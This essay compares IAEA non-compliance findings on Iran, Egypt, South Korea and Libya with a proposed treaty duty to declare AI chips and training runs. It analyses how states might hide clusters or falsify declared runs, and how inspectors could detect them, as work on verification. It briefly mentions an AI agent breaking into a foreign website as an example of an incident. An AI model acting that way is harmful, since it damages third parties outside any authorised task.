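The agency believed that Iran had run a pilot plant for processing uranium ore at Varamin between 1999 and 2003. The particles from Varamin and Turquzabad were the ones Iran never explained to the agency's satisfaction.

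In 2023 the agency stopped asking about the particles at Marivan. Iran had said that foreigners operated a mine in the area decades earlier, and the agency accepted this as a possible explanation. By 2025 the Board was demanding explanations for particles at two locations instead of three.

Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, was the hardest site to investigate because Iran had cleared it so thoroughly. The agency's case there depended on other information, including indications that someone had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal in 2002 or 2003. Iran denied, in comments published by the state news agency IRNA (2024), that there had ever been nuclear material or activity at the site. It also said that it had never had any location to declare under its safeguards agreement, and that the agency had no authentic documents to show otherwise.

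In November 2024 the Board asked the director general, by then Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment of any undeclared material. He delivered it on 31 May 2025, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board summarised the assessment's conclusions in a resolution that the IAEA published under the same title. Grossi concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency believed that the undeclared locations were part of an "undeclared, structured programme" that Iran carried out until the early 2000s.

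He could not say whether Iran had used up the material or mixed it with declared material, or whether it was still outside safeguards. The agency also could not account for some of the uranium from the Jabr Ibn Hayan Laboratories, where Iran had made uranium metal in undeclared experiments between 1995 and 2000.

Iran replied on the day of the report that the allegations concerned "past decades" and that it had no undeclared sites or activities, according to Eghtesad Online (2025). The age of the work is relevant to how dangerous it is now, but a state has to account for any uranium it still holds, however old it is. On the agency's evidence, the store at Turquzabad was in use until 2018, only a year before the inspectors came.

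### What the Board found in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted its resolution by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. It found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation regarding undeclared nuclear material and activities at multiple undeclared locations" constituted "non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement".

The Board formally charged Iran with failing to co-operate. In the preamble, it only noted Grossi's conclusion that Iran had left material undeclared. The Board had also based its finding against North Korea on obstruction, which it could prove from its own correspondence with the state. Iran's obstruction did concern undeclared material, however, and the Board also complained of "inaccurate explanations" and of sites that Iran had cleaned up before inspectors arrived.

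The Board found only that the agency was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion of nuclear material to a weapon. It did not find that Iran had diverted any, or that Iran had a nuclear weapon or was building one. Western officials suspected that the traces were further evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, Ynetnews reported, but the resolution does not include that finding. Grossi was also worried about Iran's rapid accumulation of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had declared and which no other state without nuclear weapons was producing.

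The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) had called for a referral to the Security Council. The Board postponed the referral, as it had in 2005, and wrote that it would decide the "timing and content" of the report to the Council later.

### From the finding to the referral

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 25 June Iran's parliament voted to suspend co-operation with the agency, and the president approved the decision a week later, according to UN News (2025). Grossi responded that a domestic law could not change Iran's obligations under the treaty.

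On 9 September he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Britain, France and Germany had already asked for the return of the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had suspended, and the sanctions came back into force on 28 September. The three governments cited Iran's violations of that deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, so the June finding was not the legal basis for the sanctions. Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement in response to the sanctions.

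In November the Board passed another resolution, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, as reported in JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). The resolution asked Iran for information about its enriched uranium and the bombed sites. Iran then formally cancelled the Cairo agreement, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

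A second US-Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution recalling its finding from the year before and regretting that Iran had done nothing to remedy its non-compliance. The resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), also demands complete information on Iran's nuclear material and access to check it. By then the dispute was mostly about material that Iran had declared. The agency could no longer verify a large stock of highly enriched uranium it had monitored until the attacks.

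On 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, the Board took step 5 and referred Iran to the Security Council. Twenty-three members voted for the referral, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Western sponsors listed the meetings at which the Board had put off its "mandatory obligation" to report, and argued that more time was unlikely to change Iran's course. The referral imposes no sanctions by itself, and Russia and China can veto any new ones, as IntelliNews pointed out in *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

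Grossi told the Council on 27 October that the agency still could not verify that Iran had diverted no material, and about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. Remote monitoring had shown no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites but 440 kg of uranium*. Iran was letting inspectors work at the Bushehr power station but not at the bombed sites. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the agency could not demand inspections of those sites until it condemned the attacks on them (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*).

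### What Iran, Russia and China object to

On the day of the referral, Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that the statute requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach before the Board can find non-compliance (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). Najafi added that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material in Iran. This would be a good answer to a charge of diversion, but the Board had made a different charge. The absence of reported diversion from declared stocks also provides little evidence about material that was never declared.

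Najafi also complained that the Board was reopening a closed inquiry. The Board had ended its inquiry into Iran's past work in December 2015, as part of the nuclear deal, after a "final assessment" by the agency. Iran had reason to expect this to settle the matter. But inspectors took the samples from Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan in 2019 and 2020, and if the agency is right about Turquzabad, Iran was storing undeclared items there when the Board ended its inquiry.

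Iran has a stronger argument about the period since the attacks. Najafi said that the bombing had made safe access "materially impossible", and cited the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that can excuse a state when events prevent it from performing a treaty or radically change the circumstances. The agency itself had pulled its inspectors out because of the danger. The United States, a sponsor of the resolution, had helped to bomb the plants it now wanted inspected.

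That argument can't excuse failures that began in 2019. Al-Monitor's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) noted that the finding of non-compliance predated the war and concerned the unexplained traces. The argument is also hard to apply to written information, which Iran could send without letting anyone into a damaged building, though Iran may fear that attackers would use a list of its uranium locations to choose targets. The government has since attached conditions that have little to do with safety. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, and Eslami wants a condemnation.

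Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". They had made a similar complaint in June, when they also rejected the return of the UN sanctions, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. The Board is political. Its members are governments, and about a third of those voting in September abstained or voted against. But the statute deliberately gives the last three steps to governments, and the evidence in the first two comes from inspectors.

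Araghchi objected to how other states use a finding. In a June 2026 letter to Board members' foreign ministers, he recalled that the 2025 attacks began less than 24 hours after the Board's vote, and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover. The timing doesn't prove that the vote caused the attacks, but it gives other governments a reason to hesitate before voting for a finding, even when they accept the inspectors' evidence.

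### South Korea, Egypt and Libya

In 2004 and early 2005, before its first finding against Iran, the Board dealt with three other states that had failed to declare nuclear material and activities, but it handled them quite differently.

| State | What it had not declared | How the omissions came to light | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | A nuclear weapons programme | Libya disclosed it in December 2003 | Made a finding in March 2004 and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only" |
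| South Korea | Experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium | South Korea disclosed them in 2004 | Endorsed a chairman's conclusion in November 2004 |
| Egypt | Imported uranium and thorium, fuel rods, and irradiation experiments | The IAEA followed up published documents | Endorsed a chairman's conclusion in early 2005 |
| Iran | Centrifuge tests and experiments with uranium compounds and metal | The IAEA investigated in 2003 | Made a finding in September 2005 and referred Iran in February 2006 |

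A chairman's conclusion summarizes the Board's discussion. It can express concern, but it is not a resolution and does not put the state in formal non-compliance.

South Korea's undeclared experiments came to light in 2004 because the country was preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which covers more than the original safeguards agreement. The government said it discovered in June that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had carried out laboratory experiments without telling the agency. They had enriched uranium, partly with lasers, and had dissolved a small irradiated fuel assembly to get a solution of uranium and plutonium. Officials insisted that the government had not known about or authorised the experiments.

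If that is true, the wider declaration made the government search its own laboratories. If some officials did know, they had to choose between admitting the experiments and signing a new false statement. Either way, the self-reporting model predicts this kind of correction, since the experiments were over and South Korea lost little by admitting them.

The Board agreed with ElBaradei that the failure to report was "of serious concern", but it welcomed South Korea's co-operation and noted that the quantities were small and there was no sign of further experiments. Goldschmidt thought politics had also played a large part in the Board's response. The Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse, and South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. In his view, South Korea was plainly in non-compliance. Its undeclared work had lasted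 a long time, and some of its first responses to the agency could be interpreted as attempts to conceal it.

Libya's omissions were the most serious of the three, since it admitted it had worked on nuclear weapons for years. The Board found it in non-compliance but commended it for correcting the breaches, and the Security Council welcomed its decision to give up the programme. The United States lifted some sanctions the next month and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. In January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council. The finding of non-compliance didn't prevent these benefits, which Libya received for abandoning its programme.

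### The "merely technical" defence

Egypt failed to declare 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. It also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in three undeclared laboratories. Egypt told the agency that it had been unclear about its obligations, especially for small amounts used in research.

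The case for leniency had some merit. Much of the work was old, and there was no sign of military involvement or a policy of concealment. Some of the work had appeared in scientific journals, which would be odd for a state with a secret bomb programme. Everything the agency had uncovered would have been legal if Egypt had declared it and let inspectors in.

Goldschmidt answered the excuses one by one. Some of the experiments took place between 1990 and 2003, so not all the work was old. Egypt had published only some of it, and if that were enough, a state with a secret programme could publish an article somewhere and claim a "minor reporting oversight" when inspectors caught it. The amounts were small, but so were Iran's, and the Board had not thought those trivial. Most importantly, he rejected the excuse that the activities were legal in themselves. If an omission mattered only when the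 hidden activity was forbidden, states would have little reason to declare anything, and inspectors could not know which undeclared activities were innocent.

He did not think every failure warranted a finding of non-compliance. Any one of Egypt's failures would probably have belonged in the agency's annual report on safeguards, but their number and duration justified a special report to the Board. This is a sensible standard because inspectors can establish what a state left out, and for how long, without knowing the government's motives.

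Egypt's case also shows what can happen when the Board leaves a matter without a finding. The agency found more undeclared material there after its report of February 2005, some of it in a nationwide search that Egypt began after October 2006. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from Inshas, an Egyptian nuclear site. Egypt suggested that contaminated containers had brought them in, and the agency couldn't identify the source. Yet in its annual report for 2008, the agency described the issues it had raised in 2005 as "no longer outstanding", according to *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (Goldschmidt, 2009). It also concluded that all Egypt's declared material remained in peaceful use. Goldschmidt called this conclusion correct but misleading, because it did not cover the undeclared material. He saw no grounds for accusing Egypt of deliberate evasion,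 but he objected to the agency's silence.

### Discretion or inconsistency

The Board may have sensibly weighed how grave each of the four cases was and how far the state co-operated. Co-operation explains the consequences fairly well. Libya opened everything and was welcomed back, South Korea and Egypt corrected their records and suffered no penalty, and Iran faced sanctions after it went back on its bargain. Such a policy gives a state that has made a false declaration more reason to correct it than if the Board punished Libya and Iran alike.

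The gravity of the breach explains less, since Libya had run a weapons programme and was reported to the Council only "for information", while Iran, where inspectors had established reporting breaches but no weapons programme, ended up under sanctions. Neither factor explains why South Korea and Egypt avoided a finding of non-compliance. Libya co-operated at least as fully as they did, and the Board still found it in non-compliance.

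On the other reading, this inconsistency weakens the duty to declare. Goldschmidt warned that the Board had set "unfortunate precedents", which Iran was exploiting to argue that its own referral was improper. The damage is hard to measure. Iran would surely have contested its referral anyway, and there is no evidence that any state hid material because of the Board's leniency toward South Korea. But the Board made a charge of double standards harder to answer by treating the same kind of omission as a breach in one country and a matter of concern in another.

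The Libyan case suggests how the Board could keep its discretion and avoid most of the inconsistency. It can make a finding whenever the facts support one, then decide what to do next based on the state's co-operation. Goldschmidt proposed that the Board treat every special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the director general wrote otherwise, and that it make retroactive findings on South Korea and Egypt, with referrals for information only. South Korea would then have had an adverse finding on its record, along with praise for correcting the breach.

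Some governments might object that if every special report counted as an accusation, the agency's staff would write fewer of them and bury awkward cases in the annual report. In his early 2009 article on non-compliance, Goldschmidt thought this risk very low because the staff would not dare to cover up something that might later prove serious. But a few months later, writing about Egypt, he complained that the staff seemed reluctant to report their findings fully and promptly, which gives the objection more weight than he had allowed.

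The statute creates a similar difficulty for the Board, because a finding of non-compliance commits it to a referral. Members who don't want a case to reach the Security Council have a reason to vote against the finding, whatever the inspectors have shown. A referral for information lowers the stakes only if states trust that it will remain informational. Governments sympathetic to Iran will find that harder to believe after June 2025.

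## What states would declare about AI training, and how omissions would show

The IAEA's Board has often disagreed about false declarations, but it had declarations to judge. As of early October 2026, no treaty obliged states to declare AI chips or training runs. The United States and China agreed to more modest steps when Presidents Trump and Xi met in late September. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they will hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents.

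States would use such a channel to report things that had already gone wrong, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign website. Under a declaration duty, they would report equipment and computations whether or not anything had gone wrong. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A duty to declare training would also need domestic reporting rules and an agreed threshold, because companies own most of the chips and a government can't declare a run it doesn't know about. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

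The closest working precedent is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which binds companies rather than states. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model passes that total, or after the developer learns that it will. If the Commission learns of such a model from another source, it can still designate the model.

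Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules on such models, including the duty to notify, and separately for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fines can reach 3 per cent of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In both cases the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but it does not have to show that the model is dangerous. The Act allowed the Commission to impose these fines from 2 August 2026, so the power is only months old.

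A treaty would have to require more than the EU AI Act does. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the ones a government would most want to hide. It also requires no register of chips, so the Commission has less to check a notification against.

### A draft treaty with numbers in it

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, have drafted a treaty that covers chips, clusters and training runs. MIRI expects that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from advancing towards that point. The researchers concede that the political will does not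 exist and that their numbers are guesses. But the draft is specific enough to test, which makes it useful even to readers who don't share their fears.

| What the state or its companies have or do | Size | Duty under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model made before the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Other training run | Above 10²² FLOP | Report before it starts, and wait for approval |
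| Cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Register, and keep in a monitored facility |

The ban would cover models that already exist. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Few individuals would have to register anything, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A state would have to report a training run before it begins and supply the code, the data and an estimate of FLOP. This is similar to the IAEA's modified rule on new nuclear plants. The EU's two-week limit makes it easier for a developer to say that it was going to report later.

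However, governments have a reason not to report a training run. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run in writing, so a government that reports one gives its main rival a veto over it. *Article IV*, a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is less strict and lets a state go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer.

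The draft could also turn a reporting breach into an underlying one. Under its Article II, the parties would assume that AI development aims at superintelligence if the coalition has not authorised it and it violates "the limits described in Article IV". A case could depend on the word "limits", as it could on the "and" in Resolution 1441. If "limits" covers only the bans, an unreported run of 5 × 10²² FLOP is only a reporting breach. If it also covers the reporting rule, the same run counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, even though inspectors might have approved it on request. The narrower reading is better, because defining an unreported run as an attempt to build superintelligence doesn't make the omission stronger evidence of one.

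States could also start with declarations and add bans later. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes an early stage in which the United States and China notify each other of major training runs in advance and periodically disclose the hardware behind their most consequential systems. If they made these notices binding, failing to give one would be a breach even though the training itself was legal.

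### Where the reporting rule depends on honesty

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them can perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Scher and colleagues assume that they achieve half of their maximum, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, the time to reach 10²² FLOP is:

10²² ÷ (0.5 × 1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

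Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about four years. Many developers now train partly with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. The draft counts those operations in full, so the two times fall to about seven days and two years.

The registration rule therefore supports the ban fairly well. Passing 10²⁴ FLOP on a single unregistered cluster would take years, by which time the model would probably be out of date. The rule does much less to support the duty to report. A laboratory with 16 H100s, which it need not register, could complete a reportable run every week or two. Inspectors would have no reason to visit, so the coalition would learn of a run only if the laboratory reported it or somebody informed on the laboratory.

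Drafters could narrow this gap by raising the reporting threshold. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers would need a year to reach 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so a threshold at that level would be much harder to cross on unregistered chips. Drafters can't close the gap by lowering the registration line, because a run of 10²² FLOP at the same precision would take a year only if the largest unregistered cluster were about a third of an H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so the coalition would have to register gaming computers.

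Scher and colleagues accept the gap because they think runs this small probably pose little risk. They want medium-sized runs reported partly to see how quickly algorithms are improving despite the restrictions on research. If they are right about the risk, a laboratory that doesn't report a small run deprives the coalition of information but doesn't endanger anyone. The omission would still be a breach, but such breaches would be common, which would make them weaker evidence of anything worse.

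The definition of a run also needs care. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, stops, and later continues training it with another 8 × 10²¹. Each part is below the reporting line, but the total is above it. The six 90-litre fermenters raised the same problem. The EU's rule avoids it by counting the cumulative computation used to train a model, and a treaty could do the same.

### Counting chips

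Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to give the coalition a register of its clusters, with the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and wait for approval.

Inspectors could check the correctness of such a register by random sampling, as Garwin proposed for tanks. If a state had registered a million chips and secretly moved 1 per cent of them, a sample of 299 would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the diversion, provided the state couldn't put forged serial numbers on substitutes. Because of the 14-day rule, the state couldn't claim that a missing chip was in transit. It could claim an emergency transfer, which the draft allows it to report afterwards, so drafters would need to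 define an emergency narrowly.

Completeness is the harder part here too. Inspectors can't sample a chip that was never registered, so they would have to start from the number of chips in the world and look for a balance gap. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, describe in *How to Catch a GPU* how far public researchers have got with this. The paper's figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

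Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be about 0.5 per cent of the world total. If each chip were as powerful as two H100s, 50,000 chips, or 0.25 per cent, would match the capacity of 100,000 H100s. A million chips are currently untraced, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Most of them are probably in ordinary businesses that outsiders haven't identified, so the gap doesn't show that any hidden clusters exist.

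Inspectors can calculate how accurate the bookkeeping must be in the same way as for plutonium. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest cases and want a 95 per cent chance of noticing 100,000 missing chips, the standard deviation of the error in their total can be at most about 30,000 chips, or 0.15 per cent of 20.2 million. To notice 10,000 missing chips, they would need to be ten times as accurate.

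Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because each chip is a separate object with its own serial number. An inspector with the factory's records can ask where a particular chip is instead of arguing about an average. Few companies hold these records. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could therefore check declarations against sales records for most of the world's AI chips, as UNSCOM could check Iraq's account of its growth media against what Iraq had bought.

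But China has an emerging chip industry, so for some chips the state making the declaration would also have authority over the factory that holds the sales records. Investigators who learn from sales records that a company bought 200,000 chips would also still have to find out where it put them. Epoch AI has traced only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large and visible sites.

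Scrapped chips could produce the largest gap in the accounts without any cheating. If owners threw away 1 per cent of the world's chips without a record, about 200,000 would be missing, enough for two large clusters. Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons in 1991 caused the same problem. Under the draft, a broken chip therefore counts as a working one until the coalition certifies its destruction, and states may not destroy chips unsupervised. These rules would help only with chips that break after the agreement begins. For chips that broke earlier, inspectors would depend on each state's first declaration, as the IAEA did in North Korea in 1992.

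### Finding an unregistered cluster

A secret training run may leave little behind except a file, but the cluster that performed it will still be in its building a month later. Failing to register a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is itself a breach, so an accuser has to prove much less about the cluster than about the training run. The accuser must show that the chips exceed that threshold, that they form a cluster under the treaty's definition, and that the register omits them. This can be done by counting chips and tracing cables, without knowing what the chips computed.

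The owner of a cluster below the threshold can offer an innocent explanation for it, so a violator could spread a training run over many small clusters in different places. The draft already forbids this, because it counts chips networked to work together as one cluster. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) pointed out that inspectors who found one small cluster might be unable to show that it was part of a larger one, and its owner could deny doing anything prohibited.

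In April 2026 MIRI widened the definition so that a cluster must also be registered if its chips have too much total memory, even if their computing speed is under the limit. MIRI estimates that a violator would then need several times as many sites, at much higher cost. Some unregistered clusters that an owner could previously have explained away would now be a breach if discovered, though the change doesn't make small clusters any easier to detect.

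MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a network spread over a huge number of sites could stay secret, because technicians would have to visit every site and some of them would talk. This argument is good for such a network but weaker for one medium-sized building with a small, loyal staff.

Satellites can find the largest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from other buildings, but is less distinctive at smaller sites. The last column of the table assumes half utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

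| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building this small | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months |

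A facility with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres. An array of cooling towers on such a small building would stand out, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A 100-chip facility would stand out less, because 43 per cent of all American commercial buildings have packaged air-conditioning units like the ones it uses.

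Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, which most offices don't. But while an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world use more than 10 MW, 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, and millions of commercial customers have loads of about that size. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's co-operation, which a government hiding a cluster could block.

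Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. The figure depends on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer (2025) built a program to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one, but there were only four of those, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A program that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so this program's real limit could be well under 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows what is possible but not the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

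A government could make a large cluster harder to detect by putting it inside a factory that already has cooling towers and a large electricity supply. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues are a little more optimistic and think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

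On either view, the registration line of 16 is hundreds of times lower than the size that inspectors could reliably find from outside. A facility of 1,000 H100s might look like a supermarket and could pass the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks. A higher limit on training would leave a smaller gap. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared ban training above a set limit. The MIRI draft's limit is the lowest, while one of the others sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP and two set it at 10²⁷. A hidden facility of 10,000 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a violator in a hurry would have to build one large enough to be conspicuous.

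But a limit that high permits more dangerous models, and it would permit more capable ones every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year as algorithms improve. After three years, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh as much. The drafters would have to keep lowering the limit, and the facility that a violator needs would shrink with it. MIRI proposes restricting research on algorithms as well, which would require separate and much more intrusive inspections.

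For smaller clusters, inspectors would depend mainly on people reporting what they know. Under the draft, states would protect and offer asylum to anyone who reports concealed chips, undeclared data centres or the "falsification of declarations". Buyers, electricians and cooling engineers could know enough to be useful, but a smaller facility employs fewer of them and leaves fewer permits and invoices.

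Inspectors then have to get into the building. Under the draft, a state must admit them within 24 hours of the coalition's Executive Council calling for a challenge inspection, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year. If satellites flagged 1,000 suspicious buildings in a large country, visiting them all would take fifty years. The Council must also approve every inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious flaw, because these two states are the most able to hide a large cluster. Such a veto would be lawful under the draft, whereas North Korea's refusal in 1993 was itself a breach.

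An unregistered cluster would not always be a sign of deliberate concealment. MIRI compares 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and some universities will miss the deadline or misread the definition. A 24-chip cluster in a physics department is probably a clerical failure. It is much harder to imagine an innocent explanation for 5,000 chips in a disused mine, although both are the same kind of breach in law.

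States will be most reluctant to register military clusters. The draft includes these but allows less physical access to sensitive sites. An enemy could also use a complete register to choose targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips at declared sites, because other states could disable them more easily if a party persisted in violating the agreement. A government that remembers the strikes on Iran's declared enrichment plants might not consider that an advantage.

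### Checking a declared run

A state could also register its cluster honestly but lie about what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten list two ways to audit a declared run: cryptographic proofs of training and re-running the declared work. Three of the eight proposals they compared include re-running the work.

Suppose a company declares a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It hands over the code and data, and it saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals during training. An inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints, loads the earlier one onto chips he trusts, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If the two differ substantially, the company did something other than what it declared.

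The inspector needs to repeat only part of the run. If the company had falsified a tenth of the intervals, checking 29 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Even for a run at the 10²⁴ limit, repeating 1 per cent of the work takes 10²² FLOP, or about 15 days on 16 H100s. The comparison needs some tolerance because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so repeating even an honestly declared run rarely gives exactly the same result. A wider tolerance lets a dishonest company hide more.

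Re-running shows that a declaration is correct, but it cannot show that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would need a balance for computing time as well as for chips. Suppose a registered site with 10,000 H100s declares that all of them spent the month answering users' questions. If a tenth of them were training a model instead, those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. To detect this, inspectors would have to account for the site's chip time to well within 10 per cent, and for a site ten times as large, to within 1 per cent.

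With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model have to exchange data much faster than chips that only run one, so inspectors could detect training by measuring the traffic between chips, or install slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. The distinction is less clear for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The draft counts this as training, but much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which resembles running a model to answer questions. A treaty would need to specify whether that computation counts towards the total.

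None of these checks is ready for use between rivals. Scher and colleagues call research on AI verification "nascent". They think current chips probably have security flaws that would let an owner bypass remote monitoring. They also cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a state cheating in secret. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site.

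Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect monitoring of declared facilities to work, largely because inspectors who can't verify what the chips are doing can have the power cut off. Cutting the power would stop a forbidden run, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had lied. Proving a false declaration would still depend on the immature methods.

Inspectors might also work backwards from finished models. If a company released a model that no declared run could have produced, the model would itself be the undeclared item. The draft partly provides for this check by requiring states to hand over checkpoints of declared runs on request, including the final model. If a developer publishes a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), inspectors could compare them directly with the models on file. If the developer offers the model only as an online service, inspectors would have to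 compare its answers instead, which is weaker evidence.

This check is even less developed than re-running, and Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison does not include it as a category. Inspectors would need to estimate a model's training computation from outside, and Scher and colleagues note that confident estimates exist for only some models because developers publish so little. A developer could also claim that a new model was an old one with too little further training to require a report. A government that trained a model for its own intelligence service would never release it, so inspectors would have nothing to compare.

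## Whether a declaration duty would deter undeclared training

A government considering training an AI model in secret has to weigh what it would gain against what it would lose if discovered. A declaration duty mainly affects the loss. How much it adds to that loss depends on how often evidence surfaces, what the evidence proves, and how other governments respond.

### The expected cost of a secret run

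Suppose an agreement bans training above a certain size, and a government breaks the ban using chips that nobody else knows about. The loss it should expect depends on six quantities. The values used here are invented, and the loss is in arbitrary units.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chance that a trace of the run or its cluster surfaces in time for a response to matter | 0.4 |
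| *v*₀ | Chance that the trace proves forbidden training | 0.2 |
| *v*₁ | Chance that the trace proves at least a failure to declare | 0.9 |
| *c*₀ | Chance that proof of forbidden training brings a serious response | 0.8 |
| *c*₁ | Chance that proof of non-declaration alone brings a serious response | 0.6 |
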